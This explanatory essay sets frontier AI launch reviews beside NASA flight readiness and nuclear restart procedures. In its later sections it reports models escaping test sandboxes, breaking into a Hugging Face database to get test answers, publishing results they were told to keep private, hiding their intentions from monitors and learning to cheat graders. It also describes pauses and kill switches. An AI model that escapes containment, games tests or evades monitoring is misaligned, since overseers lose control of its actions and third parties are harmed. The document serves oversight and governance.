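# Go/no-go launch decisions for frontier AI systems: who certifies readiness and who authorises the launch

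## What a launch decision is, and the two judgements inside it

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the tasks users had authorised and for telling them what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

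Companies that build frontier models make a go/no-go decision about each new one, in which they approve the launch, approve it with conditions, delay it or refuse it. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do at the time. In practice, that means a large general-purpose system that writes, programs and increasingly carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Since each new model is stronger than its predecessors, nobody has a record of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the people in charge have to judge from tests.

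A launch can be internal or public, and staff often work with a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes internal deployment, in which the company's employees use a model for practical work, from external deployment to people and organisations more broadly. It says the company holds a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### Readiness and permission

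A go/no-go decision contains two judgements that are easy to confuse. One is whether the system is ready, which reviewers decide by comparing it with criteria that the organisation wrote down beforehand. A readiness certificate is the reviewers' signed statement that a named system, in a named configuration and use, meets stated safety criteria, with its open issues listed. The configuration must be named because the same model can be harmless as a chatbot and dangerous once it has internet access and a company's passwords, so clearing the chatbot does not clear the model with that access.

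The other judgement, launch authorisation, is whether to put the system to use and accept the remaining risk. Someone with the power to commit the organisation makes this decision. Test results inform it but don't settle it, because the person authorising the launch must also decide whether to launch now or in a month, whether to include all users or a few hundred, and whether the benefit is worth the harm that could still happen. NASA's reviews before a spaceflight are an older example of keeping the two judgements separate.

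Either judgement can go either way, which gives four combinations. The examples that follow are invented.

In the ordinary case, a system is both certified and authorised. For example, reviewers certify that a new coding assistant meets the criteria for business customers, but note that it sometimes invents the names of software packages. The chief executive reads the note, accepts the problem and authorises the launch.

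Less often, a model is certified but its launch is held, which is easy to mistake for a safety failure. Suppose reviewers clear a model that answers medical questions, and the chief executive then learns that half the team that watches for misuse will be away in the last two weeks of December. She delays the launch until January, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

When a system is uncertified and held, both judgements are negative. For example, testers might find that an office assistant deletes files its users had told it to leave alone. The reviewers then refuse to certify it, and the chief executive calls off the launch. Going by OpenAI's public account, GPT-6.1 Astra is a case of this kind.

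The remaining case is a system that is authorised but not certified. For example, reviewers might want three more weeks to test a model that finds security flaws, while criminals are breaking into hospitals through a flaw the model can locate. If the chief executive overrules the reviewers and gives the model to forty hospitals immediately, that may well be the right decision. It would look much worse if the reason for the hurry were a rival's launch on Monday. In both cases, the company's records show that the reviewers declined to sign and who overruled them. If one person made both judgements, the records would probably list the system as ready, because the person who wanted to launch it would also decide whether it met the criteria.

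OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows this last combination. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate can approve or reject its recommendation.

### Where the criteria come from

AI companies set out their criteria for the most severe risks in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve such policies. All twelve companies described protective measures for deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine had set capability thresholds, and nine had stated conditions for halting a deployment. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still describes its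 own that way. However, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory tools, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. Safeguards must be in place before a High model is deployed, and a Critical model must also have them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to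 release it.

OpenAI has since applied the upper level, Critical, to the cybersecurity capabilities of Astra, the forerunner of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company judged that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A launch was still possible, but it had to meet a higher standard of protection.

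Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model. Developers monitor how people use the model, restrict who gets access, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and guard its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users who exploit a model and for a misaligned model that causes harm on its own. A measure that works against one may do little about the other. For instance, checking customers' identities does not protect against a model that ignores its instructions.

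The thresholds do not cover everything reviewers may care about. According to OpenAI, the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was in how it behaved during ordinary tasks, so a company that certified only against dangerous abilities could have passed the model.

The criteria can also change. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate to that level. In August 2026, after finding that Astra might be such a model, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the framework dated from 2023, so there were decent reasons to revise it, and the company had paused some training in the meantime. Still, outsiders can rely less on a finding of readiness when the organisation that wants to launch can also rewrite the criteria.

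Anthropic has loosened the link between threshold and obligation in a different way. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs thresholds with measures the company plans to take itself and more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to taking the more ambitious measures on its own, arguing that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others carry on. With fewer fixed requirements to check, reviewers working under such a policy have to weigh more arguments.

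### Residual risk, where the two judgements meet

Residual risk is the risk left after accounting for safeguards. Some always remains, partly because tests can miss things. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to bring out those abilities after testing ends.

In principle, reviewers estimate the residual risk and the person who authorises the launch decides whether to accept it. In practice these judgements overlap, and how much they overlap depends on how the criteria are worded. If the criterion is that monitors must catch 95 of 100 staged attacks, a reviewer can report the result and leave the decision to someone else. OpenAI's criterion is looser. Its Safety Advisory Group must judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and in doing so it also considers the risk that other companies'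 models already pose. Judging what is sufficient partly means deciding how much danger the public should bear, so the technical body can make much of the moral decision even when a separate body authorises the launch.

### Documents that do a certificate's work

AI companies rarely use the word "certificate". At OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is a set of documents: a Capabilities Report on what the model can do, a Safeguards Report on the protections and the risk that remains with them in place, and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on both.

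At Anthropic the nearest equivalent is the Risk Report. The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), has some of the structure of a certificate. It argues for a series of numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and gives a list of limitations and an overall assessment. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and each covers all the models in public use at the time, so a report need not coincide with any one launch. (The company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.) The reports also contain what Anthropic calls a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks. That is the reasoning behind an authorisation, so the same document contains both judgements, and readers have to work out where the finding ends and the decision begins.

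Two other documents often come up, the system card and the safety case. A system card is the public document that a developer issues with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It informs outsiders and is not necessarily the document that anyone inside the company signed off on. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Of all these documents, it comes closest to a certificate. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In November, the company wrote that it had introduced them.

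### Why organisations keep the two apart

The usual argument starts from the interests of each launch's executive sponsor, the senior manager who owns the launch, finds its resources and argues for it. The sponsor gains if the launch happens and loses if it is delayed. This can bias even an honest sponsor, because test results on a new model are often ambiguous, and someone who has promised a product for October will tend to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

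Anthropic accepts this reasoning for outsiders. Under its policy, the external experts who review its Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in the company or family, romantic or household ties with anyone there. It also looks for reviewers whose success does not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar firms. No company could hold its own staff to that standard, because the business that gains from the launch pays their salaries. The pressure is also considerable, as Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and the company reached a valuation of $2 trillion that day, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

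David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for twelve of its launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* also reports the company's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. This is one former employee's view, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra only days before he published it. Even so, his account complicates the case for separation, because OpenAI already had a separate advisory group under its 2025 framework. If Robinson is right, giving reviewers their own body does not free them from pressure to meet launch dates.

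A different argument concerns who may accept risk on other people's behalf. Most of the people a bad launch would hurt have no say in it. An expert can estimate the chance that a model helps someone carry out an attack, but she can't determine from her expertise whether strangers should have to live with that chance. A named person with the authority to stop the launch has to accept the risk and be accountable for it afterwards. OpenAI assigns the acceptance of residual risk to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The arrangement also helps the reviewers, because they can report a bad result without having to cancel a product themselves.

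### The case against

The most obvious objection to a second decision-maker is delay. OpenAI says its safety requirements slow the pace of releases, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" after the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, according to Scripps News. Those delays come from safety work as a whole, and a second decision-maker accounts for only part of them. It does add time, though, because one group has to write up the evidence for another, wait for it to meet and then answer its questions. OpenAI limits this delay by letting its leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group if necessary, so that the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's wording, but this also leaves the reviewers with no power to stop a launch.

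Separating the two judgements can also blur responsibility. After a harmful launch, the reviewers can say they only checked the criteria, and the executive can say the experts had signed. A single decision-maker cannot shift the blame this way. Anthropic comes closer to that model. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, together decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. But combining the judgements makes a launch against the evidence harder to see, as in the hospital example.

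The objection that deserves most attention is that certifiers may sign for a doubtful system to avoid a fight, because they know someone more senior will make the real decision and assume that the executive will catch the problem. The executive sees the signature and assumes the certifiers have dealt with it. Two checks can then be weaker than one careful person. A company can guard against this by having certifiers write down each open issue and having the person who authorises the launch accept each one in writing. This works only if the certifiers list their real doubts, including any that might stop the launch.

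## How spaceflight and nuclear plants separate the certificate from the go

Before each launch, NASA officials review the open issues and sign a certificate stating that the rocket is ready. In 1986, the certificates for the Challenger launch omitted the fault that destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew. Both the procedure and its failure are unusually well documented.

### Launching a satellite

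NASA's simplest procedure covers launches it buys from rocket companies, usually to carry a scientific satellite or probe. Directive NPD 8610.24C, *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005, revalidated April 2025), requires three reviews and a poll.

| Step | When | Who chairs it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Vehicle Readiness Review | 30 to 60 days before launch | Manager of the Launch Services Program | Certifies that teams can start joining the spacecraft to the rocket |
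| Flight Readiness Review | About 3 days before | NASA Launch Manager | Certifies that final launch preparations can begin |
| Launch Readiness Review | No later than 1 day before | Director for Launch Services, or the programme manager as delegate | Authorises entry into the countdown |
| Final commit-to-launch poll | About 5 minutes before | NASA Launch Manager | Confirms that NASA is ready to launch |

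The Launch Services Program is the NASA office that buys and oversees the rockets. (The directive also gives a range of 3 to 12 days for the Flight Readiness Review, depending on how the preparations run.)

Each review must close the actions the previous one left open. Suppose the chair of the first review learns that a valve closed slowly in a test. The chair can let the work go ahead and order a second test. The Flight Readiness Review must then close that action, and the Launch Readiness Review must close any actions the Flight Readiness Review added. No further review follows, so an issue still open on the last day goes to the people who must approve the countdown. The programme keeps a record of every review and the outcome of each action.

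At the end of the Launch Readiness Review, officials sign the Certificate of Flight Readiness. The signatories are the programme manager, the launch manager, the director of the spacecraft's mission, a representative of the rocket company, an official from the launch range, and the programme's independent technical authorities for engineering and safety. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the space shuttle. They wanted it to have direct funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost, according to NASA engineer Kennedy's *Balancing Public & Private Partnerships for Future Human Spaceflight* (2018).

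Even with a certificate of readiness, a rocket needs a separate "go" to launch. About five minutes before launch, the launch manager asks each party for a "go", and all of them must give it before the final part of the countdown can begin. After that point, nobody may waive a mandatory launch constraint. The launch manager passes NASA's "go" to the rocket company, whose own launch director runs the launch.

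Still, the two judgements are less separate than this sequence suggests. Officials sign the certificate at the end of the meeting that approves entry into the countdown, so anyone who wants to withhold a signature has to do it a day before launch, in front of colleagues who are waiting to start. The same people also take part in both judgements. The launch manager chairs the Flight Readiness Review, signs the certificate and gives the final go.

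According to NASA's *Meeting & Review Schedule*, an undated guide to the same process, the safety office and NASA's chief engineer chair an earlier, separate review about 30 days before launch. They assess the mission's open work, technical problems and chance of success independently of the people running it.

### Certifying a rocket that will carry people

Certification was a much larger job for the Space Launch System, the rocket in NASA's Artemis programme of Moon missions. *Flight Certification Approach for NASA's Space Launch System* (Kress, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024) describes how the programme prepared for the rocket's first flight, the uncrewed Artemis I mission of November 2022. The purpose of certification was to affirm that the rocket was ready and to tell managers what risk remained.

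Engineers certified that the design met its requirements, that the rocket as built matched the design, that the particular mission stayed within the design's limits, and that the people and procedures were ready. A mission that went beyond the certified design needed either a written argument for flying anyway or someone's formal acceptance of the risk.

The engineers also started from a baseline estimate of each hazard and the measures that controlled it. If a control later proved weaker than planned, perhaps because a part had missed a requirement, they re-estimated the risk. The certificate could then show how far the actual rocket differed from its design.

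Unfinished work didn't automatically block a signature, because the programme could record an exception and approve a plan to close it. But the programme manager chaired the board that decided which issues to record on the certificate. The manager was also responsible for the schedule and the budget, and was in effect the launch's executive sponsor.

Certificates of Flight Readiness also vary in what the signatures cover, and the amount of checking behind them can differ greatly. On the shuttle, NASA engineers had reviewed all of the main contractor's analysis. Under the Commercial Crew Program, NASA buys rides for its astronauts on privately owned spacecraft and has less access to the engineering. Its engineers therefore endorse only the safety of the flight, not the mission's chance of success, and only in areas where they have reviewed data, as Kennedy explains.

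Artemis II was the first of these missions to carry astronauts. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, and Lori Glaze, acting head of the directorate in charge of the mission, signed its certificate on 12 March 2026, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Review Certification Signing* (2026). Participants in the review had polled "go" to proceed towards launch, with some work still open, and NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) gave 1 April as the target date.

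That left 20 days between the certificate and the planned launch, compared with about one day in the satellite procedure. The longer gap separates the two judgements more clearly and gives managers time to finish the open work, but it also leaves more time for conditions to change after everyone has signed.

### Challenger

NASA held the Flight Readiness Review for the shuttle Challenger on 15 January 1986 and certified every part of the vehicle as ready. The weather then changed, and on 27 January, the day before launch, the forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

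This alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against hot gas. Cold rubber is stiffer, so the engineers feared the rings would seal too slowly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, later reconstructed that night from testimony.

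In a conference call that began at 8:45 pm, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. More gas had blown past the seals on that flight than on any other. Joe Kilminster, the manager who signed Thiokol's flight certificates, said he couldn't recommend a launch either.

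The NASA managers on the call, who were from the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, pushed back. George Hardy said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch limit on the eve of a launch, which might keep the shuttle from flying until April. The evidence was mixed. Gas had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued hardest for a delay, admitted that he couldn't quantify the danger.

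Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 pm Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended a launch, which he confirmed in a signed fax.

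Lund later told the commission that the burden of proof had switched without his noticing. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night its engineers tried and failed to prove that the boosters would fail.

The officials who gave the go knew none of this. They included Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Gene Thomas, the launch director. Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 pm to discuss the rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained this by saying that the issue belonged at his level, that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it, and that it broke no launch rule.

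The three officials also did not know that the booster joints had been under a formal launch constraint since July 1985, or that Mulloy had waived it six times in a row before Challenger's flight. Kilminster did not mention the O-ring problem in his certificate of 9 January, and the commission found no mention of it in the several inches of readiness review papers.

Challenger launched at 11:38 the next morning. A joint in the right-hand booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

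The commission judged it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. The decision-makers testified after the disaster, when few people would have admitted that they would have launched anyway. But Thomas testified specifically that if he had known of the 53-degree recommendation, he would have waited for the temperature to reach 53 degrees.

A certificate can therefore reach senior managers without the dissent behind it, even when every signature is genuine and every review takes place on schedule. Thiokol's managers recommended launch after an argument, and Marshall's managers treated the recommendation as resolving it. William Lucas, Marshall's director, saw Kilminster's fax at about five in the morning and considered the question settled. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimously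 against the flight.

A warning about ice also failed to stop the launch the same morning, but for a different reason. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice from the launch tower might strike the vehicle. Its representative told a meeting at 9 am that the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. The president of Rockwell's space transportation division thought this meant no, but Aldrich took it to mean a small extra risk and went ahead. The ice played no part in the accident. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and also criticised NASA for seeming to require proof that a launch was unsafe. One member, General Donald Kutyna, observed that people polled before a launch must answer "go" or "no-go", not "maybe".

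Kress and colleagues report that, before certifying the rocket for Artemis I, NASA's Space Launch System programme held three trial assessments that drew on findings from the Challenger and Columbia investigations. The second focused on how people at different levels of the organisation told one another about risk.

### Starting a nuclear facility

The US Department of Energy gives dissenting opinions a separate place in the report that goes to the decision-maker. The department owns reactors, laboratories and weapons sites, and contractors run most of them. A separate regulator oversees commercial power stations under different rules. The department's current order on starting its facilities, DOE O 425.1F, dates from 5 August 2026. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026) applies to the two more dangerous of three hazard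 categories.

When the department reviews a facility, the team normally spends one week on documents, one on site watching demonstrations and interviewing staff, and one writing its report. The team leader may not assess a facility he or she is directly responsible for, and the department tries to apply the same rule to the members. The report must conclude whether the facility can start safely, and members who disagree can explain why in a minority opinion.

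The report then goes to a manager called the Startup Approval Authority, who decides whether to authorise the start. If the team has found a fault that would make the start itself unsafe, the contractor must fix it first. A longer-term problem can wait until afterwards if the contractor has an approved plan to correct it. The manager authorises the start in a memorandum separate from the team's report.

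In an older version of the order, the Department of Energy expected managers to get the facility ready themselves and then bring in the review team to confirm it. It warned that the reviews were not meant as "tools of line management to achieve readiness". If managers use a review to find out what is still missing, the reviewers become part of the project they are judging.

The Secretary of Energy, or someone the secretary designates, approves the first start of a reactor. Other Department of Energy officials approve the start of other newly built facilities, and restarts after the department has shut a facility down for safety reasons. But on the department's own sites, a senior official of the contractor can approve a restart after a shutdown of more than two years or after a major modification. The contractor also carries out the review in those cases, so the same company certifies the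 facility and authorises the start, although its reviewers may not assess their own work.

This is looser than the order it replaced. Under the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), the contractor normally reviewed the facility and certified it as ready, and a department team then reviewed it again before anyone could authorise the start. For the two more dangerous categories, department officials also approved restarts after a year's shutdown or a substantial modification. The nuclear model that AI companies might copy is therefore changing, and the full separation now applies mainly to new facilities and those the department has closed as unsafe.

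### How far the comparison with AI holds

A flight certificate describes a fixed object. Once NASA has certified a design, later reviews look only at what has changed since the previous flight, as Kennedy describes. Changes that affect the whole vehicle can still be hard to spot, as Kress and colleagues concede, even though rocket engineers have drawings to work from.

AI developers have a harder time because they may update a model every few weeks, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools, and even a little extra training can alter behaviour they didn't mean to change. Reviewers therefore can't assume that earlier test results still hold for that behaviour, and need to repeat some of the old tests as well as run new ones.

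Failures in AI models are also harder to explain. Thiokol's engineers could name a part, a mechanism and a temperature, even though they couldn't calculate the odds of failure. When an AI model does something its user didn't authorise, its developer can often reproduce the behaviour without knowing what inside the model causes it. Reviewers can therefore honestly certify less about a model than about a rocket. They can say that the model met stated criteria in the situations they tested, but usually not how close it came to failing or which unfamiliar situation would make it fail.

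That difference is smaller than it appears, because the strongest argument against launching Challenger was that no shuttle had flown in such cold, and this required no theory of how it would fail. Reviewers can argue the same way about AI. If every test of a model lasted a few hours and customers will leave it working alone for a week, reviewers can object to the longer use without predicting what will go wrong. Since each new model goes beyond past experience in some respect, they will often be in Thiokol's position, with good reasons for worry but no proof, and they will usually lose the argument if the company makes them prove that the model is dangerous.

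The third difference is that a rocket launches once, whereas a developer can release a model to a hundred employees, then to a few customers and then to everyone, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. This is an advantage, although withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done or recover stolen weights. Gradual release also removes the moment when everyone has to answer go or no-go. Each step may look too small to need a decision, much as Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint one flight at a time and the officials above him never considered the six waivers together.

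A nuclear facility is the closer match. It runs for years while people modify it, and the Department of Energy's order requires a new review after a major modification. The order also requires, where applicable, a startup plan with graded operation and further tests after the start. A team can split a review into segments, considering the delivery of nuclear fuel separately from its loading. An AI company could, for example, certify a model for use only by its own staff and without internet access, then require a new certificate before anyone connects it to the internet or offers it to customers. The certificate would lapse if the company changed the model or its tools in any way that reviewers had agreed in advance to treat as major.

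The handling of doubt transfers best to AI because it doesn't require understanding how the system fails. If Moore had received the engineers' chart with its 53-degree limit alongside Kilminster's fax, he could still have approved the launch, but he would have known he was overruling the engineers. An AI company can arrange this with little effort by having reviewers write their own objections and having the executive who authorises the launch read them in full, instead of relying on a manager's summary.

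The company also has to ask reviewers whether they disagree. At the end of the conference call on 27 January, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, and nobody spoke up. Boisjoly, who did disagree, testified that no one had polled him. Asking a whole room just after a senior manager has announced the recommendation is a poor way to find out what reviewers think. It would be better to ask each reviewer by name beforehand and record their replies.

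## Deciding which models and changes need a launch decision, and when

Before anyone gathers evidence, a company has to decide which new models, and which changes to existing ones, need a go/no-go decision, because reviewers can object only to launches that reach them. A rule for this is hard to write because the models change so often. If every change goes to the review board, its members will soon be approving changes they haven't read, but if too few go, a dangerous change can launch with approval only from the team that made it.

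### OpenAI's triggers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances what AI can do, including significant agents that only staff will use;
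- a significant change in the conditions of use, such as releasing a model's weights, adding major features or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), if the existing reports no longer fit;
- an incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller one trained on a larger one's outputs), that turns out to be unexpectedly more capable by a significant margin.

A covered model must go through automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group sees the results. The group also has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This keeps the launch's sponsor from making that decision, but only if someone refers the case to the group. A product team that thinks its update is plainly minor would see no reason to refer it.

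The third trigger can apply even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a company has cleared a model that customers reach through its website, where staff can spot misuse and close accounts. If the company then publishes the weights, it permanently loses both protections.

The fourth trigger, an unexpected gain from an update, can be detected only by testing. A company therefore needs to run at least a quick test on every update, including the ones it expects to exempt. OpenAI designed its automated tests for frequent releases, so they would suit this purpose, although the framework requires them only for models it already covers.

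Versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This exemption saves reviewers a lot of unnecessary work, but it will apply to fewer models as more of the originals reach the High threshold.

These triggers may not last. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the rewritten framework will combine safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI appears not to have published it by early December, so the 2025 triggers still apply. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update.

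### Three stages with a review between them

OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 describes three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between each stage and the next. During research, the company trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. Frontier training there has no live internet access. The company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during research because it can't yet trust the model to behave.

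Once staff start using a model for practical work, they can give it access to more of the internet, to Slack, and to the company's code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. The sandbox then no longer provides most of the protection, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding systems. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

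By that measure, internal deployment can be a bigger step than the public launch. The public launch adds many more users, some of them malicious, but a model that staff use internally may be able to reach the systems the company uses to build and test later models.

The companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically test models during training, before deployment and after it. But a company can test a model at every stage and still let it move on without anyone's permission. OpenAI's post adds a requirement for that permission.

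### The Hugging Face incident and the training pauses

OpenAI now wants decisions this early because of two incidents it disclosed in July 2026. Both involved models or model versions that had never been available to the public.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff limited use of a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, the model posted benchmark results publicly after OpenAI had told it to keep them private, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

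In the other, more serious incident, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. The models left the closed test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer it was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

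Tests are meant to supply the evidence for a launch decision, but this one caused harm before anything had been launched, so running a test can itself need a go decision. The 2025 framework partly addresses this. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it must choose a checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through training, and review it. This protection depends on the forecast being accurate, and the company acknowledged after the incident that its safety assumptions had been too weak, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

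According to a New York Times investigation carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, two employees had emailed executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A company spokesman said OpenAI takes such concerns seriously. If the account is right, the release date was already shaping decisions in the research stage, and the employees had no formal go/no-go decision at which to raise their objection.

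The first pauses followed within weeks. OpenAI stopped its models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. In early August it also halted Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

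In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. According to Business Today, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said researchers would have to wait as long as it took to bring their training runs up to the new requirements.

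Under the new requirements, when a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers were instead expected to prove that launching was unsafe. OpenAI's rule depends on the monitor detecting the problem, and ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 finding that a model can learn to hide its intentions when it detects that it is being monitored. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

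A smaller escape followed a month later, on 20 September, when a research model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reports. OpenAI had already announced tighter isolation before this second escape, which suggests that inspecting a sandbox once is a poor basis for approving months of training.

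### Approval to continue training

OpenAI published guidelines on this on 28 September, while training was still paused. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account in Chinese, says the same applies to starting one. Senior leaders review the documents, and each of them can veto the run.

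The approval is conditional because the run may last for weeks and change the model as it goes. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. If someone finds a problem that undermines the safety argument, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately carry out a plan to pause every run that relies on that argument.

Reviewers must also consider where the model's output goes, because developers use models to write training data for other models and to grade those models' answers. A misaligned model can therefore affect systems nobody thought were part of the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines call for training processes that make all such uses easy to find, so that staff can undo the effects if necessary.

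In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explained that the company tracks signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue a run, modify it or pause it. If a run has begun to reward cheating, for example, a developer might correct the grader and resume the run. The people responsible for approving the run would then need to review the correction, because their earlier approval didn't cover it.

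OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. They do not govern internal or external deployment, so approval to finish training a model does not authorise anyone to use it. OpenAI calls the guidelines initial and says it is still working on a framework to codify them.

### Models that only staff use

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from July 2026, Anthropic must cover an internal model in its published Risk Reports only if the company has determined that the model could pose risks from serious misalignment or from automating research, and that those risks significantly exceed the ones in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

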